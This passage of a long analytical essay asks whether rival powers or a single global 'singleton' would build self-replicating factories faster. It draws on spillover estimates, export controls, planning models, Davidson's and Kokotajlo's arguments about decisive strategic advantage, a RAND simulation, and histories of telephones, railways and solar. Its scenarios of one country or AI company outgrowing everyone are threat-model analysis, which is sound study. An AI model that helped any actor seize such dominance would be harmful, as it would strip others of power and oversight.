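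$$\frac{T_i\cdot T_j}{\sqrt{T_i\cdot T_i}\,\sqrt{T_j\cdot T_j}}.$$

Economists used patents to score how close two firms' technologies are. The score is 1 for firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for firms with no field in common. A firm with half its patents in motors and half in machine vision scores 0.71 with a firm that patents only motors. To estimate how much outside knowledge could reach a firm, the economists added up every other firm's research, weighted by closeness. They found that the benefits of these spillovers far outweighed the harm to rivals, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

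*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap. An additional dollar of research returned 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the firm. A firm that requires a return of 13.6 percent would stop there, but a singleton with the same requirement would keep spending until the return to society fell to 13.6 percent. If each doubling of research halved the return on the next dollar, the singleton would spend about four times as much as the firms do.

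That is probably the best argument that a singleton would be faster, but the estimates come from ordinary companies, and governments in a divided world can also subsidise research. Rivalry may encourage research too. Lucking and colleagues found that a firm spent 5.4 percent more on research relative to its sales when its product rivals' research was 10 percent higher, and 12.5 percent more when the research of technologically similar firms was 10 percent higher. Useful ideas from outside therefore seem to encourage research more than competition for customers does, although an industry-wide boom could produce both patterns.

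A singleton could also spread good methods that firms now keep to themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* puts the productivity of top firms at about three times the average. Part of that gap presumably comes from knowledge that the leaders guard, and a singleton could order them to share it. Unless the singleton also rewarded them, they would have less reason to develop new methods.

### One supply chain

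A singleton that controls every supplier on Earth doesn't depend on imports, but a country that needs imported parts can't grow faster than the supply of those parts for long, and its suppliers can refuse to sell them. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth metals and the powerful magnets that contain them. Humanoid robots use these magnets in their joint motors. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that month that the controls had affected production of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

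Robots need both chips and magnets. Suppose one country can make magnets for 100,000 robots a year but chips for only 10,000, and another can make chips for 100,000 but magnets for only 10,000. Together they can build 110,000 robots a year if they trade, but only 20,000 if they don't. A single power that owned all the plants would have no reason to hold back either part.

The loss from obstruction may shrink over time. A country without access to foreign chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and engineers can design motors without rare earths, though these are usually heavier or less efficient. If both countries eventually make everything themselves, no foreign supplier can stop either from building self-replicating factories. Export controls could therefore delay the first such factory but make later ones harder to prevent.

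Rivals could obstruct each other in space too. In November 2026 *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, published a conversation between Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher. They discussed how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. The rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites, any of which would use up resources that a singleton could spend on expansion.

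Preparing for war also slows growth. A country that could grow at 0.80 a year but spends a tenth of its net output on weapons grows at 0.72. After ten years, a power that started at the same size and spent nothing on weapons would be 2.2 times as large. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the fastest-growing of the three DAOs agrees to keep to its own sector to avoid a conflict. A singleton wouldn't have to stop its fastest builders at a border. It would still need police and inspectors to keep challengers from arising, and if they cost a tenth of its net output, it would save nothing compared with the country that buys weapons.

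### Finding waste without competitors

A firm may learn that it is wasteful when a competitor undercuts it. A singleton that owned every factory and abolished markets would have no competitors or market prices to compare itself with.

A planner can calculate some prices without a market. In the hypothetical economy of smelters and workshops, which grows at 0.3 a year, each machine has to produce 0.4 machines' worth of goods a year to cover growth and wear. A machine in a smelter makes 40 tonnes of steel a year, so 40 tonnes must be worth 0.4 machines, and one machine is worth 100 tonnes. If an engineer finds a way to build a machine with 5 tonnes less steel but 0.1 more years of workshop time, the planner can compare the two. The steel saved is worth 0.05 machines and the extra time is worth 0.04, so the new method would raise growth slightly.

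The planner's answer depends on accurate reports. Suppose the workshop managers want an easy target and claim that building a machine takes 2.5 years instead of two. The planner then puts about 17 of the 100 machines in the smelters and 83 in the workshops. The smelters make enough steel for 33 new machines a year, and the workshops build all 33. Because this matches the plan, nobody at the centre notices that the workshops are idle a fifth of the time. Growth falls from 0.30 to 0.23 a year, and the economy takes 3 years to double instead of 2.3. An independent workshop that ran full time would expose the managers' false claim.

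Competition doesn't always expose waste either. One reviewer of Critch's post praised it but doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time.

Davidson suggests a way around dishonest managers in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He expects that governments or companies could command huge numbers of AI workers programmed for "complete obedience," who wouldn't seek easy targets. But he points out that human officials can question an illegal order or delay carrying it out. Davidson is concerned with the abuse of power, but losing this ability to object would also matter in engineering, where somebody has to tell the ruler that a design won't work.

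A listener commenting on Forethought's website says that markets both work out what follows from everybody's plans and reveal what people want and how much they would pay for it. The listener expects a superintelligent AI to manage the calculation fairly well but to have much more trouble learning people's preferences, unless it were a single unified agent or a group of systems with exactly the same aims. This suggests that a singleton would be better at multiplying factories than at pleasing consumers, because a factory that mainly produces more factories involves few human tastes and an inspector can count the results.

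A single director can't learn from counting that a better design existed. Suppose there are two ways to build a self-replicating factory, and the director has a 70 percent chance of picking the one that works. The right choice produces a factory in five years. A wrong choice adds ten years because people are slow to admit the mistake, so the average wait is eight years. If five rivals choose independently with the same odds, the chance that all are wrong is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 percent. Even if each needs seven years because it has fewer resources, their first factory arrives about a year earlier on average than the director's.

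A singleton could imitate the rivals by letting five divisions each choose a design. It could then give the most successful division more machines, or pass its methods to the others, without waiting for selection. The hard part would be keeping the divisions independent, because engineers who know which design the ruler favours may all choose it. If the chance of this is 20 percent, the chance that all five are wrong rises to about 6 percent, which is still far below the 30 percent for a lone director.

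A single ruler could replace much of what rivals provide by running contests between internal divisions, as long as the ruler keeps funding those that seem to be losing. A division needs that support to continue with an unpopular design, whereas a rival country can continue without anyone's permission.

### Authoritarian states and industrial growth

Authoritarian states have some of a singleton's powers, although they still face rivals. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed why such states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to human-level AI and still come to dominate industry.

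A listener quoted MacAskill as saying that superintelligence would make it easier to pass information through a large economy, especially if all the AI systems were "working for the same boss in an autocracy." This answers an old objection to central planning, that no central office can gather everything people know locally. But it would solve the problem of the workshop managers only if the AI systems report honestly.

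A single power could also have the advantage of making decisions faster. In the interview with Gultasli, Davidson said that if technology advanced ten times faster, a government decision that now takes a day would in effect take ten. He thought handing power to one leader would be an extremely dangerous solution, and preferred to have AI systems advise democratic governments and negotiate between them, with people making the final decisions. If that worked, an autocracy would lose much of its speed advantage.

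Even a temporary advantage could matter if industry grew fast enough. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent, and that China could pass 50 percent if it led on AI. China would have a better chance if building superintelligence required a huge expansion of industry.

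Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* is more sceptical. It accepts that a powerful party-state can mobilise enormous resources and produce isolated successes, but argues that an industrial revolution needs a series of innovations in technology, business and institutions, each building on the last. It says the Soviet bloc failed to keep up for this reason. The objection applies most clearly to inventing the first self-replicating factory and improving it later. Copying a design that already works depends more on mobilising resources, which even the sceptics think such states do well.

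China's recent record is also good evidence that autocracies can innovate. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) reports that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index that year. Chinese companies compete strongly or dominate in electric vehicles, drones and clean energy, and are quickly catching up in industrial robotics. But these companies compete with foreign firms and with each other, so their success is weak evidence about what a state could do without rivals.

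An authoritarian government may also choose not to use its power. The Korea Times' *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026), an opinion article, describes Chinese state media criticising companies for considering AI-driven layoffs, on the grounds that they had a duty to protect their employees. The article takes this as one sign that China was beginning to slow its adoption of AI, even though it could override workers' resistance and badly wanted to lead in technology. If so, a government can hold back from automating quickly even when it has the means and faces powerful rivals. A singleton that feared unrest could hold back more easily, since nobody would overtake it.

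### What a singleton might want

Singletons with the same machines could behave very differently. The table compares four hypothetical ones.

| What the singleton wants | Does it build a self-replicating system? | When? | How fast does it grow? | How far does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources without limit | Yes | As early as it can | Close to the maximum | As far as it can reach |
| Benefits soon | Probably | Late, if the research is slow | Fast, but below the maximum | Until more output isn't worth the wait |
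| Safety from future challengers | Probably | Early | Fast, under close guard | Only as far as it can keep control |
| Time to deliberate | Perhaps never | After it decides | As fast as it chooses | As far as it chooses |

A singleton that wanted unlimited resources would need no competitor to make it expand. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes how one civilisation could use self-replicating machines to reach other galaxies. Robots would take the planet Mercury apart and turn the material into solar collectors, whose energy would power more mining and more collectors. The civilisation would then launch self-replicating probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within reach. The plan requires no rival, but the paper provides little evidence that a civilisation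 would choose to carry it out.

Impatience would delay the first factory more than it would slow later growth. By the planner's formula, with a maximum rate of 0.80 and an elasticity of 1.35, raising the discount rate from 0.02 to 0.10 reduces growth only from 0.58 to 0.52 a year. Even an impatient singleton would want factories that recover their investment in little more than a year, but it would find slow research unattractive. A benefit 20 years away keeps 67 percent of its value at a discount rate of 0.02, but only 14 percent at 0.10. An impatient singleton might therefore put off inventing the first factory for decades and then expand almost as fast as a patient one.

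Fear of future challengers would give a singleton a reason to build early, before rebels or distant colonies could. But it would also give the singleton a reason to keep any single plant from becoming self-sufficient, because whoever seized that plant could use it to build a rival power. A fearful singleton might make all its chips in one guarded place and ration them to its other factories. Its economy as a whole could still replicate, but every part would depend on the centre. Critch's factory-factories would be too dangerous to leave unguarded. Such a singleton might not settle other planets at all, because a self-sufficient colony could break away.

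A singleton that preferred to deliberate could wait without losing territory to anyone. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord call such a period a "long reflection," in which humanity would work out what it values before making choices it can't undo. It might end in a decision to build many factories, a few, or none. People alive during the wait would still go without whatever the factories could have given them, so the singleton would have to resist pressure from its citizens.

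Critch's comparison is most plausible if the alternative to competition is a singleton that deliberates, and least plausible if it is one that wants unlimited resources. Which kind of singleton is more likely depends partly on how it came to power. Countries that formed one by treaty, to escape a dangerous race, might well want to deliberate. A country that became a singleton by outgrowing all the others would probably have built its self-replicating factories while it still had rivals, and the people or AI systems in charge would have spent years putting growth first. In that case, competition would have led to the first factory, even if a single power finished covering the Earth with them.

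## Whether competition would last

A world with several powers may lose some of them over time. If one outgrows the others, the multipolar condition that Critch compares with a unipolar one would give way to it.

### What growth does to a lead

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. If one starts eight times as large as the other, it is still eight times as large after both have grown a thousandfold.

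When two countries grow at different rates, $g_1$ and $g_2$, the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by $e^{(g_1-g_2)t}$ over $t$ years. If nothing interrupts this process, the faster country's share tends to 100 percent however small the difference in rates, as the variance rule implies.

Growth could also speed up as an economy gets larger, because a larger economy can afford more research and more robots. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output $Y$, so that $dY/dt = kY^2$ and

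$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}.$$

Output in this equation becomes infinite on a definite date, so the equation can only describe growth until something runs out. Before then, the gap in output widens even between two countries that follow the same equation, because the larger one always grows faster.

The table shows the larger country's share of output when it starts with 60 units and its rival with 40. In the last column $k$ is 0.001.

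| Years | Both grow at 0.50 a year | Larger grows at 0.60, smaller at 0.50 | Growth accelerates from 0.06 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 71% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 87% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 60% | 89% | 98% |

After 15 years, the larger country's share is almost the same whether the countries grow at unequal steady rates or their growth accelerates. But total output has grown about 5,600-fold at the steady rates and only sevenfold with acceleration. Humanity now uses energy at roughly a ten-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, so at today's efficiency, 5,600-fold growth would require about half of that sunlight. Rivals with steady growth might therefore fill much of the planet with factories before either one dominated, whereas with accelerating growth, one country could dominate when very few of those factories had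 been built.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson uses the accelerating equation to argue that the country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the paper speculative and considers what could prevent this outcome.

One obstacle is trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. Suppose the United States starts with 25 units of output and the rest of the world forms a bloc with 75. With the same $k$ as before, the American share falls below 5 percent in 12 years. If the rest of the world were five closed economies of 15 units each, the United States would have about 60 percent after 36 years. A country or bloc can therefore count on outgrowing a united rest of the world only if it starts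 with more than half of output. Davidson thinks the United States might pass half through its lead in AI, and that it and its allies together already have. Shulman's figures put the United States, NATO and Japan at only about a third, so whether the allies have passed half depends on who counts as an ally and how one measures output.

No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would badly hurt the leader's economy. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 percent of total output would still have 60 percent afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Just threatening to cut off trade might win the leader a deal that kept it on course to dominate.

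Davidson finds copying the most convincing obstacle. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy its products and take them apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, for example, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but that would make Americans poorer in the short run and might send the customers to Chinese companies. Davidson concludes that a leader with more than half of world output probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a US-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort, though a small group that had seized power might also do so.

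A bloc that succeeded might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 form a new bloc and outgrow the other 25. Seven rounds of this would leave two people. Members who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc, although a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

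A company would have a harder time than a country. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, it would have less than $1.6 trillion. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely so soon after AI matched human abilities. He later thought the company had a better chance, because its AI could be far beyond human level by the time the nine months began.

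Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new territory, the leader eventually reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after everyone had the same machines. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly everything. If each country could claim resources only in proportion to its output, expansion into space would preserve an existing imbalance but not create a new one.

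### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson's conclusion depends on how quickly technology spreads. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that AI could speed up invention 10 to 100 times without speeding up leaking and spying nearly as much, because people would still do both. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. If industry doubled every year, a country that started four years late would have one-sixteenth as much industry as the leader.

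Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later made the same objection to Davidson. He argued that engineers who took apart a product from a country advancing at 100 times normal speed would still need months or years to copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up inventing. They disagree mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson's reply is strong if the leader sells its best AI systems abroad or rivals soon match them, but Kokotajlo's objection is strong if the leader keeps those systems at home and stays six months ahead during very rapid progress.

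Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had found a mistake in his original argument. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world.) He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find ten a year, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

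A lead in time shrinks less if the leader makes most of the discoveries itself. If two otherwise identical projects keep all their ideas secret, the one that starts three years ahead stays three years ahead. Similarly, in the table, the smaller of the two countries with accelerating growth is always eight years and four months behind the larger, though the gap in their output keeps growing. When most discoveries are public, they speed up both projects and the delay shrinks. Kokotajlo's correction therefore weakens the case for a company that depends on outside research more than the case for a country that does most of its own.

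### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates a contest between a leading and a following bloc. In his model, AI can do all human work. The leader's better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI further, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and investment help the follower catch up.

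Two equations describe the contest when hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over. Let $x$ be the gap in the quality of AI and $z$ the gap in how widely the blocs use it, both measured as logarithms, so that zero means equality. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-ax+\beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\rho x-bz.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, $\beta$ measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and $\rho$ measures how strongly better AI widens its use. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, a lead grows when $\beta\rho > ab$. If $a$ is negative, better AI speeds up its own improvement more than copying spreads it, and the lead grows whatever $\beta$ and $\rho$ are.

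Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2 and the leader starts 22 percent richer, with equal gaps in quality and use. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, its lead falls below 3 percent after 20 years, provided investment adjusts quickly. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.3, the leader ends up 4.4 times as rich as the follower. A lead can therefore become permanent even if the follower steadily copies the leader's technology.

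Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. In about a fifth of them, the lead was the kind that fades. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer at the end. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent.

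These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He let $a$ range from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five-eighths of the simulations had a self-reinforcing lead in AI from the start. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about one in 18, produced a gap that large. The ranges are too speculative to show how likely dominance is, and Sytsma doesn't offer the results as a forecast. The results do show that extreme dominance within 20 years depends mainly on whether AI improves itself faster than others can copy it.

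Self-reinforcing AI also made it much harder for a follower to recover. Once the leader was five times as rich, Sytsma let the follower respond by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of new hardware. A medium-strength response prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it.

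The model has only two blocs, leaves out alliances, and keeps the rate of copying constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead could level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. Being 100 times richer also does not give the leader authority over the follower, so even his most extreme result falls short of a unipolar world.

### What could keep several powers in place

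Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason that a country can be much richer than others without having authority over them. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either because both could do it terrible damage. A nuclear power with 2 percent of world output could likewise hold its territory and keep building factories there. Deterrence might fail if the leading country became able to destroy those weapons before anyone could launch them, or if it moved most of its industry into space. Davidson sets military questions aside, so his argument covers who would produce the most but not whether the others would survive.

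Trade can also preserve smaller powers if they make something the leader needs. This protection lasts only until the leader can make the same thing, which self-replicating production would help it do. Copying the leader protects followers for longer because it doesn't depend on bargaining power, but they need enough machines to use what they learn.

Rivals could also agree to divide the territory, as the three DAOs do in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Each takes a cone-shaped sector of the Earth and the space above it, and keeps expanding there.

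This kind of division can end commercial rivalry. A DAO with exclusive rights to a third of the planet doesn't have to outbid anyone for ore or undercut anyone's prices, and competitors can't displace inefficient factories on its land. But its safety still depends on its strength relative to its neighbours. A border limits where each DAO can build, but each can still build as much as possible on its own side.

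The agreement may even make speed more important for a while. Suppose each DAO starts with a one-hectare factory and has a third of the Earth's land to fill. One that grows at 0.59 a year finishes in about 38 years, while one that grows at 0.50 takes about 45. When the faster DAO finishes, it has 30 times as many factories as the slower one, but seven years later they are equal. The slower DAO therefore has a strong reason to speed up, and the faster one has a reason to attack before its advantage disappears. Extending the sectors into space adds to the problem, because they would never be full. If the sectors turned with the Earth, the Moon would pass through all three every day, so the DAOs would need further rules about who could mine it.

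An agreement would remove the pressure to expand only if it limited the number of factories as well as setting borders, and if each side could check that the others complied. If the agreement also included a way to punish any member that broke the limit, it would come close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, which can be a binding global agreement. The three DAOs would still exist, but they would no longer decide separately how far to expand.

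The result of Critch's comparison may therefore depend on the date. Rivalry could hurry governments or companies into building the first self-replicating system, and one of them could then outgrow the rest and be free to stop growing. The earlier it won, the more of the planet would be left to spare. With the accelerating growth in the table, a winner could have 98 percent of output when the total had grown only about 60-fold, and its aims would decide most of what followed. If deterrence or a division of territory kept several powers in place, they could fill the Earth with factories without any of them winning.

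## Evidence from competing firms

Nobody has built a self-replicating factory, so the effect of rivalry on such factories can so far only be modeled. The history of ordinary companies gives some idea of whether competition makes firms invent more, build sooner or build too much. Competition selects only weakly among existing firms, but it can also change how a firm spends its own money.

### Competition and patents

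Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages invention. A firm can use an invention to get ahead of its rivals, but rivals also reduce what it earns from the invention. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that both effects are real and that the balance depends on how much competition an industry already has.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" compared 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, using data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. To measure innovation, it counted patents and gave more weight to those that later patents cited often. Its measure of competition, $c$, was one minus the industry's average profit margin after financing costs, so $c$ is 0.90 if companies keep 10 percent of their sales as profit and 1 if they make no profit.

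Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as an inverted U. In their preferred version, the number of patents in a given industry and year is proportional to

$$e^{387.46c-204.55c^2}.$$

This curve peaks at a profit margin of about 5 percent, which was typical of the industries in the study. At a margin of 13 percent, an industry would produce about 30 percent as many patents as at the peak, and with no profit it would produce about 56 percent as many.

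Inventions can also change profits, which could create a misleading pattern. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at policies that changed competition for reasons unrelated to invention, including Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

The effect of tougher competition on innovation may depend on how close the rivals are. Suppose two equally advanced companies each earn $10 million a year, and either would earn $15 million if an invention put it ahead. The invention is worth $5 million a year. If tougher competition cuts these profits to $2 million and $12 million, the same invention is worth $10 million a year. But a company that has fallen behind may lose interest in innovating. If it earns $1 million a year and could earn $10 million by catching up, it gains $9 million. Under tougher competition, it might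 earn nothing while behind and $2 million after catching up, so it would gain only $2 million.

When competition is mild, firms that fall behind catch up quickly, and most industries consist of evenly matched firms. Fierce competition makes evenly matched firms race to get ahead, but the losers stay behind, and more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower. If rival powers behaved the same way, competition would speed up their development most while they were evenly matched, and less once one had a clear lead.

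Later studies found differently shaped relationships. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, possibly because they were less evenly matched than British ones. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, list studies that found an inverted U in France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa, and a positive relationship in Spain. They conclude that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well" and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original study, so their conclusion is not fully independent. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2024) found an inverted U in a worldwide sample, but it differed between manufacturing and services.

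In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the British data, replacing the original economists' curve with one that could level off instead of falling. His model still gave a probability of more than 99 percent that the curve falls, but only because he assumed, as they had, that it has the same shape in every industry. He also doubted that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

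Even a reliable inverted U would reveal little about a single power, because the profit margins in the data run from about zero to 15 percent and every industry contained several companies. Evidence from more concentrated markets is thin and mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study in which innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, and another in which companies innovated more while they belonged to illegal cartels than after prosecutors ended the cartels.

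### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied the market for personal computer processors, where Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95 percent of sales. They built a model in which both companies choose prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade. They fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004 and simulated the market without AMD.

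Without AMD, Intel's processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster and cost 50 percent more. Performance was doubling about every seven quarters, so the faster rate would have brought each doubling forward by less than a month. Consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off, because the higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of better chips.

In the simulation without AMD, Intel kept innovating because processors last for years. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel had to compete with chips it had already sold. With AMD gone, it earned more on each upgrade and so had more to gain from a better chip. When Goettler and Gordon assumed that many more buyers were getting their first computer, the result reversed, and the monopoly innovated more slowly than the two competing firms.

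A singleton that used its own machines would have no upgrades to sell, so the simulation doesn't show whether it would innovate more or less than rivals.

Later events suggest that AMD did sometimes push Intel. Intel's mainstream desktop processors had no more than four cores (the units that do the computing) for about a decade, and AMD was weak for most of that time. AMD launched an eight-core processor in March 2017, and Intel launched a six-core one that October. But Intel must have begun designing its chip well before March, and it was also struggling with a new manufacturing process, so renewed competition from AMD may explain only part of the change.

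### Telephones after Bell's patents

Patents and processor speeds measure invention, but the growth of factories depends at least as much on how quickly companies build. The American telephone industry allows an unusually clear comparison of building before and after competition. The Bell company had a monopoly until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. It charged high prices and sold mainly to businesses and wealthy households in the larger cities. In 1884, Bell had exchanges in only 52 of the more than 7,000 American towns with fewer than 10,000 people.

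Thousands of independent companies and co-operatives then entered the market. The United States had 266,000 telephones at the start of 1894 and 6.1 million at the start of 1908, while Bell's share fell from 89 to 50 percent, according to purplemotes' *early U.S. telephone competition*. *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) gives the number of telephones per thousand people, which accounts for population growth.

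| Period | Market | Annual growth in telephones per person | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade before 1894 | Bell monopoly | 9.7% | 7.5 years |
| 1894–1907 | Open competition | 23.7% | 3.3 years |
| After 1907 | Increasing co-operation and consolidation | 5.1% | 14 years |

Thirteen years of growth at the competitive rate multiplied telephones per person about 16-fold. At the earlier rate, they would have multiplied about threefold.

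Bell refused to connect independent companies to its lines, which intensified the competition. A small company whose customers wanted to call the next city had to build its own line there. Each side then tried to sign up as many households as possible, because businesses would pay more for a network that reached more people.

The drawback was duplication, with 15 to 20 percent of subscribers in large cities paying for both networks so that they could reach everybody. That figure understates the duplicated equipment, since two companies might run wires down the same street to different houses. Still, most of the new telephones served people who hadn't had one before.

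Competition may have caused less of the growth than it appears to have. Bell had left many places without service, so any company that built there could find customers. Once companies had reached the towns that were easiest to serve, growth would have slowed even if they had kept competing. Gabel and Weiman think both this and the truce between Bell and the independents contributed to the slowdown after 1907. The end of the patents also let everyone use the technology, which is a separate change from having more competitors.

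In 1909 AT&T, by then Bell's parent company, published a comparison meant to show that competition had achieved nothing. In it, the number of telephones had grown and revenue per telephone had fallen at similar rates in cities with and without a second telephone company. But according to the purplemotes history, AT&T compared only cities that already had telephones in 1894, so it left out places that competitors were the first to reach. AT&T also didn't name the cities.

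A monopoly can also cut prices before a rival arrives, for fear of being overtaken. Bell charged households an average of $56 a year before its patents expired. By 1909 it charged $22.80 where it had a competitor and $23.75 where it didn't. In New York, Bell's local company cut the price of its cheapest service from $240 to $150 in 1894 to deter newcomers. Such cuts would make AT&T's two groups of cities look alike even if competition had caused the growth in both.

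Sweden had more telephones per person than any other country in about 1893, according to purplemotes' *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010). A Bell subsidiary, a private Swedish company, local co-operatives and a government department all provided service there, and some of them competed hard. The United States took the lead only after its market opened. This is consistent with competition speeding the spread of telephones, although Stockholm's islands also made them especially useful.

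### British and French railways

In Britain, rival companies proposed railway routes and Parliament approved them one at a time. In France, state engineers planned a network that spread out from Paris. Under an 1842 law, the French state supplied the land, earthworks and bridges, while private companies laid the track and ran the trains.

The British method produced a frenzy of railway building. Parliament approved roughly 13,000 kilometres of line between 1844 and 1846, and spending on construction peaked in 1847 at around 7 percent of national income. The table gives the approximate length of line open in each country, from the economic historian Brian Mitchell's historical statistics.

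| Year | Britain (km) | France (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 1850 | 9,800 | 2,900 |
| 1860 | 14,600 | 9,200 |
| 1870 | 21,600 | 15,500 |

Britain added three times as much railway line as France in the 1840s, but it had also started earlier. France reached Britain's 1840 length about nine years later, its 1850 length about eleven years later and its 1860 length between eight and nine years later. The delay hardly changed, so France's network grew along much the same path as Britain's, although France had more than twice as much land to cover.

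Competition is only one possible reason for Britain's head start. Britain was richer, had more heavy industry and had invented the steam railway. Its early lines paid good dividends, and interest rates were low when the boom began. French politicians spent years arguing over routes and how much the state should pay. A financial crisis and the revolution of 1848 then interrupted construction in France.

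France built railways fastest after it reduced competition. In the 1850s the government of Napoleon III granted longer leases and merged small companies into six large ones, each dominant in its region. The French network more than tripled in that decade, while Britain's grew by half. Belgium, where the state planned and built the main lines from 1834, had about as much railway for its size as Britain by 1840. Central planning could therefore be quick once a government had decided to go ahead.

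The British system wasted more. Companies never built about a third of the line that Parliament approved during the boom, and some of the lines they did build served mainly to keep a rival out of their territory. The economic historian Mark Casson later designed an alternative network using only what planners could have known at the time. He estimated that about 21,000 kilometres could have provided service at least as good as the 32,000 kilometres Britain had by 1914, which would make about a third of the network unnecessary. Parliament was partly to blame for the duplicate routes, since it could have rejected them.

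### Solar panels in China

Competing Chinese solar manufacturers recently expanded at close to the speeds in Binder's model. According to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, the country's factories produced modules (finished panels) with a total capacity of about 125 gigawatts in 2020 and 500 gigawatts in 2023. This fourfold growth in three years is a rate of 0.46 a year, compared with Binder's 0.59 for a fully automated economy without consumption. A single industry can grow this fast for a while by drawing workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do.

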